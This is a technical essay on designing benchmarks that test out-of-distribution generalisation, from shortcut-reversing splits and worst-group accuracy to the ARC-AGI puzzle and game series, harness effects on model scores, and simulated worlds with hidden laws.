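The damage was also hidden because most teams retrained their method on VQA v2 to show that it still worked on ordinary data. In VQA v2, each question comes with two photographs that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are nearly balanced and inverting the guesses barely lowers accuracy. On its yes-or-no questions, inverted guessing scores 64.1% and normal guessing 65.6%. The gap is much larger on held-back items from VQA-CP's own training data, where inverted guessing scores 55.4% and normal guessing 70.1%.

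As noted in the first section, a cue that is usually wrong is as useful as one that is usually right if you know to reverse it. On yes-or-no items, only a cue that is right half the time is useless. A full reversal is therefore the hardest test for developers who don't know about it, but becomes one of the easiest once they do. Giving the answer that was rare in training is still a shortcut, because it works on these items and fails nearly everywhere else.

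Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on the shifted test and on 8,000 held-back training items, and looking only at the "other" questions. One published method still outperformed its base model when trained and tested on those questions alone, scoring 48.1% against 43.3%. For new benchmarks, they suggest several splits that differ in which cue shifts and by how much, so that no single trick works on all of them.

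### Training on the typical items

Reif and Schwartz distrust filtering because it leaves subtle biases in the data, so they propose strengthening the biases in the training data instead. Their method uses a small RoBERTa model to sort an existing dataset into typical items, where the dataset's cues help, and atypical ones, where they mislead. Models then train only on the typical items and are tested only on the atypical ones. To sort the items, the designer can use a partial-input baseline, measure how slowly the model learns each item, or cluster similar items and pick out those whose label is unusual for their cluster.

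The clustering version split MultiNLI, the inference dataset from earlier sections, into typical and atypical items. A larger RoBERTa model trained on all the data scored about 90% on the ordinary test and 71.9% on the atypical items. When it trained only on typical items, which were 79% of the data, it scored 50.5% on the atypical ones. Training on a random 79% of the data gave 71.9% again, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the drop.

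The fall from 90% to 72% comes from choosing test items in a way that has the weaknesses of adversarial filtering, including a tendency to collect mislabelled items. The further 21-point drop is better evidence because only the training data changes. Putting back a fifth of the atypical training items recovered about half of those 21 points.

When there are only two labels, the clustering version has VQA-CP's flaw in full. Every test item has, by construction, the less common label of its cluster, so a developer who reproduced the clusters and always gave that label would score 100%. On QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, the model scored 31.3%, well below chance. The two bias-reduction methods that Reif and Schwartz tried gained less than two points each, so neither was using this trick, but a public leaderboard would encourage people to look for it.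 Reif and Schwartz recommend using such splits alongside the ordinary test, where the trick would fail.

### Reporting the worst group

Balancing the cue in the test removes the incentive to reverse it. The designer can then score each combination of answer and cue separately and report the lowest score:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups g, of (right answers in g ÷ items in g)

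Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, the best-known dataset with this kind of split. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

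An ordinary network averaged 97.3% accuracy but scored 60.0% on its worst group. The average stayed high because it weights each group by its share of the training data. If the worst group was also the smallest, which seems likely, raising its accuracy to 100% would have added less than half a point to the average.

The average was no better for comparing training methods. Group DRO, in the table, trains a network to reduce its error on whichever group that error is highest for, and requires a group label for each training image.

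| Training on Waterbirds | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until it fits the training data | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary, stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Group DRO, until it fits the training data | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO, stopped after one pass | 93.2 | 86.0 |

The two networks that stopped early differ by 0.6 points on average and by 79 on the worst group.

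The lowest of several noisy group scores tends to be below the true worst-group accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups, and each group has 50 test items, the lowest score will typically be about 86%. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds test set partly to get enough items in the rare groups. They balanced the validation set the same way, and warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data, as it usually is in practice.

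A worst-group score also measures performance only on the groups that the designer defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) kept the groups of several such datasets but changed the makeup of the rare ones, such as the mix of species in the rare bird groups. One method that had slightly outperformed the paper's own on the original data then lost about 34.7% on its worst group.

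### Two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one planted cue, but real photographs have many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, in which a system must tell city cars such as sedans from country vehicles such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of training images.

They then trained networks to ignore one cue, without targeting the other. The table compares ordinary training with group DRO given only the background labels. I converted their reported gaps into accuracies.

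| Test images | Ordinary training | Group DRO, background labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Only the background misleads | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Only the object misleads | 86.5 | 69.1 |
| Both mislead | 29.3 | 39.5 |

Correcting for the network's reliance on the background made it much less accurate on images where the object was misleading. Similarly, with all four methods that used labels for one cue, the gap for the other cue grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. Worst-group accuracy would not have shown this, because the worst group contains the images where both cues are misleading, and accuracy on those images rose.

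*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that removing the background shortcut can lower accuracy on images with a misleading object even if the network relies on the object no more than before. In its simple linear model, the intended feature and the shortcuts each have a fixed strength, which is added to a total when they point to the right answer and subtracted when they mislead. The answer is right if the total is positive. Suppose the car has strength 2, the background 1 and the object 2.5. When only the object misleads, the total is 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the answer is right. Without the background, which happened to offset part of the object's effect, the total is −0.5 and the answer is wrong. When both mislead, removing the background raises the total from −1.5 to −0.5, so the worst case improves. Alavi proves that in this model removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy,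 and his experiments with deep networks showed the same pattern.

A designer who suspects several cues should therefore report results for every combination of them. This soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no cues make 1,024 combinations for each answer. Steinmann and colleagues also point out that such tests confirm only that a model avoids the known shortcuts.

### Holding out whole sources

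A designer who can't name the cue may still know its likely source. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic distribution shifts, includes a task called Camelyon17, in which a system must predict whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. Hospitals stain their tissue differently, so the test uses a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training patches and 33,560 same-distribution test patches from three hospitals, and 85,054 test patches from another hospital.

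Those numbers are less impressive than they look because the new hospital's patches come from just ten slides. The same-distribution patches also come from the slides used in training, so a drop in accuracy at the new hospital mixes the effect of a new hospital with the effect of new slides. Holding out some slides from the original hospitals would separate the two.

Holding out a source also doesn't guarantee that the cue breaks, as the earlier example of chest tubes in X-rays shows. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar point about the satellite images in WILDS, where the test images are from later years than the training images but don't reverse the training correlations.

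Researchers have proposed many training methods for coping with new sources, usually called domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of them with plain training, which only minimises the average error. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. On each, they left out one domain at a time and trained on the others. They gave every method the same network, the same image augmentation and 20 random choices of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

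The remaining question was how to choose among the 20 settings. In an ordinary benchmark, developers choose using a validation set that resembles the test set, but here nobody is supposed to have data from the test domain. Earlier papers used various rules or didn't specify theirs. The table gives average accuracy under three rules.

| Choose the settings that do best on | Plain training | Best of the eight methods |
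|---|---|---|
| Held-back items from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| A training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Items from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 |

No method beat plain training by as much as a point under any rule, even though picking the best of eight after the fact favours the specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are more cautious, crediting plain training's strong results partly to a bigger network and better augmentation and saying that some rival methods might also improve with similar care.

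Coloured MNIST, one of the seven datasets, shows how much the rule can matter. It consists of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in a way that varies between domains. When the settings were chosen on the test domain, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2%, nearly 12 points above the 58.5% for plain training. When they were chosen on the training domains, it scored 51.8% and plain training scored 52.0%. A leaderboard that let each team choose its own rule could have shown either result.

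Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method include a rule for choosing its settings. They also recommend that researchers label any result that used the test domain to choose settings, and limit how often they query that domain. A benchmark designer can also supply a validation set from a third source, separate from the training and test sources.

### Holding out combinations

A language benchmark can hold out new combinations of familiar words for the test. Someone who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice". In *Generalization without systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether networks can do the same, using SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network must translate into actions. In one split, "jump" appears in training only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" also appear in longer commands, and the test uses "jump" in the longer ones.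 According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks of the time were almost perfect on a random split of SCAN but did very badly on this split and on one that required longer sequences of actions than those in training.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) did the same for a larger part of English grammar. The system must turn a sentence into a logical formula, and the test covers 21 kinds of new combination. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. Systems did worse when the test rearranged familiar structures than when it put a familiar word into a familiar structure where that word hadn't appeared before.

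Such a split is fair only if the training data gives some reason to prefer the intended rule. A network that has seen "jump" only by itself has no evidence that the word combines with others as "walk" does. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) says that the networks that failed had memorised biases present in the training set. People do better partly because they already know how verbs work. So SCAN tests whether a network starts out with a preference for rules that combine. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show whether the network can learn such rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) raises the opposite concern, that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation.

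The output format can also distort the results. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas strongly affect scores. A model may have the meaning right and still fail because of the notation, so very low scores on COGS were weaker evidence than they seemed. A designer can check for this by rewriting the answers in an equivalent notation and rerunning the test.

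### Models trained on the web

All these splits assume that the designer knows what the system trained on. When a model is pretrained on much of the web, nobody outside the developer knows this, and the training data may include the held-out examples, as it certainly does for a phrase like "jump twice".

Work from 2025 suggests that many older image tests no longer separate the leading models. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent models score near the maximum on the tests built to go with ImageNet, the standard photo-classification dataset, and that nobody can tell whether the models generalise better or were trained on the same distortions. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that standard tests of new domains don't separate the domains well. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, does well on these tests without further training, perhaps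 because its training data included similar pictures.

The obvious remedy is to find data that the models haven't seen, but it is hard to show that they haven't seen it. *OODBench* (2026) estimates how much its items overlap with the training data of open models. For closed models, it infers that the items are out of distribution because the models score lower on them. This is weak evidence, since items can be hard for many other reasons. Li and colleagues instead invented six kinds of distortion that are unlikely to occur on the web. These were difficult for models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, though the best models tested already matched or beat the best human observers.

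Comparing groups still works without knowing the training data. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training photos of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and they overlaid a similar one on all the test images. A network trained only on ImageNet lost 26.7 points of accuracy. Versions of CLIP lost 4 or 5 points overall, but their accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16. The overlay could lower accuracy by making objects harder to see, but this wouldn't explain the rise on cartons. CLIP had probably learned the same cue from the web, where photos of cartons often have such watermarks.

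If a model does worse when only the cue changes, it relies on the cue, whatever it trained on. If it does equally well, it may have learned the intended rule, or it may have seen enough examples of both kinds to answer correctly without learning the rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the task's goal or hidden assumptions change.

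Waterbirds and UrbanCars are therefore still useful for comparing training methods that start from the same model, as Alavi did in November 2026, but much less useful for ranking models with different and unknown training data. Ranking those models requires tasks that can't have appeared on the web, so some designers use puzzles with newly invented rules, such as the games of ARC-AGI-3, whose private set is meant to differ from the public one.

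## Puzzles and games with unstated rules: the ARC-AGI series

When every item has its own rule, a system can't learn the rule in advance, so it must work it out during the test. The best-known benchmarks of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which began in 2019 with a paper by the software engineer François Chollet, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two systems become equally good at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the faster learner is more intelligent by this definition.

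A test of this ability has to control both prior knowledge and practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the three versions of the benchmark were designed to do this. The foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, maintains the series and runs a yearly competition.

### A new rule for every puzzle

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest.

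The answer to each puzzle is a whole grid, so there are no answer options to compare. Guessing is very unlikely to work, because even a 3 by 3 grid has a billion possible colourings. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. Each puzzle is different, so memorised answers don't help. The foundation also keeps some puzzles private for official scoring.

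ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with more steps. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with about 30 in the first version. More than 400 untrained people tried the new puzzles, with two to ten people on each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Their results showed that people could solve every puzzle without practice, but not that a typical person could solve all of them.

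### How the first two versions wore down

The winning program in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force. It tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced all of a puzzle's examples. With 100 operations, there are a million chains of three and 100 million chains of four, so the method works for short rules and becomes impractical for long ones. This method dominated the competitions for the next three years.

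A search like this may well find the intended rule of an individual puzzle. It is a shortcut only when its success is used to claim that the system learns new skills efficiently. A person chose the operations with ARC in mind, and the computer may have tried a million wrong rules before finding the right one.

Search has also become much cheaper. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver that uses no neural network and scores 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. The solver looks for the program that best compresses the examples, and people can read the rules it finds.

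Neural networks began to do well in 2024, when the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). The main advance was test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet calling the result a surprising and important step and noting that OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training set. This was a legitimate use of the set, but it makes the score weaker evidence about how o3 would handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

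The foundation thinks developers' models then went much further, whether or not the developers intended it. A model can invent new ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. Together they cover most of the kinds of rule the test is likely to use, so none of them needs to match a private test puzzle. The model then has much less to work out during the test.

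A private test set that resembles the public one gives little protection against this. It stops a model from memorising the answers, but it is still close to a same-distribution test and has the weakness described in the first section.

The foundation's evidence comes from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The prompt presented the grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, however, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Even if the model had a list of ARC's ten colours, randomly matching them to the numbers would get both right only about once in 90 tries.

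This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material in training. It is weaker evidence that Google trained it on large numbers of similar puzzles, since the public puzzles and their colour code had been on the web for years. It also doesn't show how much the familiarity helped. A designer could measure that by replacing the numbers with arbitrary letters, and by testing on private puzzles whose rules differ in kind from those of the public ones.

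By late 2026, specially built systems had largely solved ARC-AGI-2. A team from NVIDIA had won the 2025 competition with a score of 24% by training a small model on synthetic puzzles and then on each test puzzle's examples. On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, which earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

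These systems ran without internet access, so they couldn't call a commercial model. The field has moved far from searching through a fixed library. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top system, which scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. In it, several agents each write a program for a puzzle's rule and test it on the examples. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers.

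At the other extreme, Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the same leaderboard. Such a small model can't have much general knowledge, but it did better than the previous year's winner. A system that can do little except ARC therefore seems able to earn a good part of an ARC-AGI-2 score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with short turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and has up to seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Players get no explanation of what the moves do or how to win and must find out by acting, whereas the static puzzles supplied all the evidence at the start.

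The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures such as keys, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". Their public names are four-character codes, because a descriptive name might give away the goal. Each game combines several mechanics and has a series of levels, starting with an easy one that serves as a tutorial. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

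The foundation also wanted each game to be new. As a practical test, it treats two games as probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than separate programs for each game put together.

Taken literally, this test catches very little. Suppose the shortest program for one game has 300 lines and the shortest for another has 200. A program that solves both must have at least 300 lines, which is only 40% shorter than the combined 500, so the pair passes however much the games share. With the shortest possible programs, a pair could fail only if both programs had the same length and one program of that length solved both games. Real programs are usually longer than they need to be, so the test may flag some other pairs. It looks like a way to find near copies, and developers have to notice looser similarities themselves.

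To rule out winning by luck, the foundation ran random players for up to a million moves and required that they never finish any level after the tutorial. It also mapped the states a player can reach in each level and estimated how often random play would win, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. The tutorial levels seem to be exempt, because random play wins the paper's example, the first level of the public game ls20, once in 355 attempts.

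Random play is a weak baseline, however. In a 30-day trial competition in 2025, the winning entry, StochasticGoose, used a small network that learned which moves would change the picture and tried those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up, which kept a map of the states it had visited, scored 6.71%. Both were mostly searching for a winning combination, with little idea of the goal. An audit of such games should therefore include a few search programs that need little compute, as well as a random player.

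At a centre in San Francisco, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with about 20 minutes for each. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. That is true of people as a group, but as many as eight of the ten testers could have failed any given game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

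The final set has 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. The private games are harder, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. Half of the private games are "semi-private", meaning the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk that they leak. It keeps the other 55 for the competition.

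ARC Prize (2026) says that the hidden games can't be memorised. The history of ARC-AGI-2 suggests that this isn't enough, so the difference between the public and private games is the more important safeguard. It makes the benchmark an out-of-distribution test for models trained on the public games or variations of them. This safeguard is weaker if a developer trains on a much wider range of generated games, because a game's code can check whether the player has won, just as a program can check a puzzle's solution.

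### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a system needs. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the printed formula gives the level a score of

S = (min(1.15, h/a))²

The score for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to the system's actions. A system that needs as many actions as a person gets 100%, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The ratio is squared to penalize trial and error. The human action count is roughly the median among testers who finished the level.

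Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. The game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, with unfinished levels scored as zero. This score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system finished. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose a system finishes level 1 as efficiently as a person, needs twice as many actions as a person on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4.

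| Level | Weight | Efficiency (h/a) | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 0 | 0 |

The game's score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/15, or 15%, which is below the 40% cap. The cap is 40% because the three finished levels have 6/15 of the weight, and it applies however quickly a player finishes them.

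The paper's text limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows about 132%. The difference matters when a system is very quick on some levels and slow on others. For example, a system that reaches the cap on the first four levels and half of human efficiency on the fifth scores 96.5% for the game under the formula, but 85% under the limit in the text. The paper also states in one place that every game has at least six levels, but its scoring rules are based on five.

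To limit costs, the foundation stops a system that uses more than five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because such a slow level would earn less than 4% anyway, but levels are played in order, so a stopped system also misses all the later ones. For example, a player that matches the human number of actions on every level except the second, where it needs six times as many, would score 87% without the limit but about 7% if the limit ended its game at level 2.

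The score counts only actions in the game, not reasoning, tool calls or simulated play, so a system may try millions of moves in its own model of the game and then make the best one. This seems right for a test of whether the system has understood the game, because the simulation helps only if it is accurate. But a high score doesn't show efficiency in a broader sense. The score also leaves out the practice that a system had before the test, although Chollet's definition of intelligence includes it.

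### From under 1% to 100%

At launch in March 2026, no leading model reached 1% on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. A model that finishes only the tutorial level of a five-level game, at human efficiency, scores 6.7% on that game. If it did this in one of 13 games and scored zero in the other 12, its average would be about 0.5%.

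The scores then rose within months. The table gives results on the foundation's official setup, now called the Standard harness, and on a second setup it added later. Scores are percentages, and a model's best score in each column may come from a different reasoning setting.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
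| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones are from Faisal. ARC-AGI-1 was a hard test for about five years and ARC-AGI-2 for less than two. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months, at least under the more generous setup. The foundation is working on a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

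Entrants in the 2026 competition built systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, ran them offline on limited hardware, and had to publish their code before receiving an official private score. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. It tests its guesses about a game with short sequences of moves, and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files it can read later.

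These scores show that a modest open model can learn unfamiliar games when engineers organise the process well. They are weaker evidence of how the model would perform without that help, which the foundation's main leaderboard is meant to measure.

### How much help should a model get?

The foundation wanted its official scores to reflect a model's general ability without special preparation, just as a person can walk into the testing centre unprepared. It therefore tried to exclude two kinds of help. Someone who knows the public games can build a system specifically to beat them, and the foundation demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Someone who knows only the format can still train a model on many similar games, or give it strategies that are useful only in ARC-AGI-3.

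At launch, every model received the same short prompt, which said little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The foundation supplied no tools. Each reply carried over to the next turn, so the model could leave notes for itself.

The evidence for this policy came from an experiment in which several researchers built harnesses with access to only three of the public games, and the foundation then tried the harnesses on the others. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The foundation concluded that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to new games.

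Two games are a small basis for that conclusion, although the foundation says the split was just as extreme across the set. The foundation took one model's jump from 0% to 97.1% on a game as proof that models could read the grids well enough. But if the model improved because it could search its own history, the 0% did not measure whether it could understand the game. The foundation might also have considered whether models could remember the grids.

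In May, the foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored under 1%. It found three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. After reading this analysis, OpenAI looked at runs by its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It agreed that the model played badly but blamed much of this on the harness.

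OpenAI's models produce hidden reasoning before they reply, and the official harness discarded it after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for one level of a public game called vc33, and a model that needed as many would have lost the start of the level from its record before finishing.

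OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and instead of deleting old messages, it used compaction, which summarises the model's record when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and public games are poor evidence of a model's absolute ability. But OpenAI compared one model with itself on the same games, so the easier games can't explain the rise. It didn't report the effect of each setting separately. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The settings contain nothing about ARC and don't count as targeting under the foundation's definitions.

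Other harnesses are harder to classify. The most successful one on the public games asks the model to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the game so far, and use it to plan moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and almost 99% with two Claude models. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a different model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. This inflates the scores somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain a rise from 13%.

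Writing down rules and testing them is a general method of inquiry, but the researchers chose it for games in which it works especially well, and one might expect a model that is good at discovery to think of it unprompted. Adding tools doesn't always help. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a general-purpose agent harness with memory and code tools that scored only 5.2% on the public games in May. Developers can also have a program tune the harness automatically, which makes the distinction between general and specific help even harder to enforce.

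By September the foundation had begun to report two scores for each model, one using the Standard harness and one using the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own system for preserving private reasoning and compacting long records. This table shows GPT-6 Astra's results at four reasoning settings, with the cost of each run.

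| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The foundation's own test on the private games supports OpenAI's complaint. Preserving the reasoning added between 36 and 60 points for the same model at the same setting. More reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost under the Standard harness, because the model needed fewer actions. It hardly changed the score under the adapter, where there was almost no room left for improvement.

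Which score to use depends on the claim. The adapter is the fairer basis for comparing a model with a person, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But its score reflects the model and its developer's memory system together, and outsiders can't read the reasoning that passes from one turn to the next. The Standard harness is useful for ranking models from different developers because it tests them all under the same conditions, but it favors models that write good notes over those trained to rely on private reasoning.

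It makes sense to report both scores, as the foundation now does, and to treat a large gap between them as a finding about memory. Gemini 4 Argon's gap in December was almost 48 points. A reader who saw only its 49.8% might wrongly conclude that it couldn't work out half of the games.

The ARC Prize Foundation also depends on some of the companies whose models it ranks. It names five AI laboratories as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3 and has set up a panel of outside academics to audit its testing.

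### What Astra's notes show

The foundation was struck that GPT-6 Astra turned an unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

The notes and the action counts support each other. A player who moves at random, or searches as StochasticGoose did, can't finish level after level in fewer moves than a person. Doing that requires predicting what each move will do. The later levels provide some further evidence because they combine earlier mechanics in new ways, so a rule that worked only by coincidence in level 1 would often fail in level 4. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that Astra finds rules good enough to plan with in games it hasn't seen.

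A player can win a level using rules that differ from the ones the designers wrote. Suppose a block slides until it hits a wall, and the wall is five cells away in every position the player meets. The rule "the block moves five cells" then predicts everything the player sees. Winning requires only one path that works, so the score can't distinguish the two rules. A designer would have to test the player's rule in positions the player never reached, or compare the stated rule with the game's code, as audits of ARC-style puzzles have begun to do. A model may also write down one rule and act on another, so its notes alone can't establish which rule it used.

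The results also don't show how much of Astra's speed comes from earlier practice. A model that had played a large number of generated games would need less exploration in a new one. Some practice is unavoidable, since human testers also have experience with video games. But Chollet's definition measures skill relative to experience, and few people outside OpenAI know what Astra was trained on.

Measuring action efficiency can also leave out other costs. The maximum setting under the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. Human testers attempted about nine games per session and were paid the equivalent of $13 to $16 per attempt, plus a $5 bonus for each success.

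The foundation calls Astra's result a step change in what leading models can do, but says it isn't proof of human-level general intelligence. Every ARC-AGI-3 game is deterministic, with fixed mechanics and a definite way to win. The same move in the same position always has the same result, so one careful observation can answer a question that would take many observations in a world with noise or hidden causes.

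## Simulated worlds with hidden laws, and how to tell which rule was found

A player can win an ARC-AGI-3 game with a rule that differs from the one in the game's code, and the score won't show the difference. To address this, some designers write a law that no textbook contains, build a simulated world that obeys it, and ask the system to work out the law. They can then check the answer against the exact law, which is seldom possible in real science.

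The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Write a law that is plausible but unpublished, often by altering a familiar one.
2. Build a simulator that returns observations, usually with some noise.
3. Give the system a fixed budget of experiments and let it choose them.
4. Ask for the law in words, and as a formula or program.
5. Test the program's predictions in conditions the system hasn't seen.
6. Compare the stated law with the real one.

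Steps 5 and 6 often disagree, so a benchmark with only one of them can mislead.

### Two laws that look alike up close

Suppose the true force between two objects is exp(−r/100)/r², where r is the distance between them. This is close to 1/r² at short range but decreases faster at long range. One system proposes 1/r². Another, which is allowed to adjust the constant and the exponent, proposes 0.994/r^2.025. The table shows how far the true force is below each proposal.

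| Distance r | Below 1/r² | Below 0.994/r^2.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 39.3% | 32.7% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 58.5% |

If the test stays between r = 1 and r = 5, all three laws pass, and more data from that range separates them only slowly. If each measurement of the force has 5% noise and the overall constant is unknown, it takes about 13 measurements at each end of the range to separate the true law from 1/r² by two standard errors. Ruling out the adjusted power law takes more than 600. One measurement at r = 1 and one at r = 100 would separate the true law from 1/r² by about 14 standard errors.

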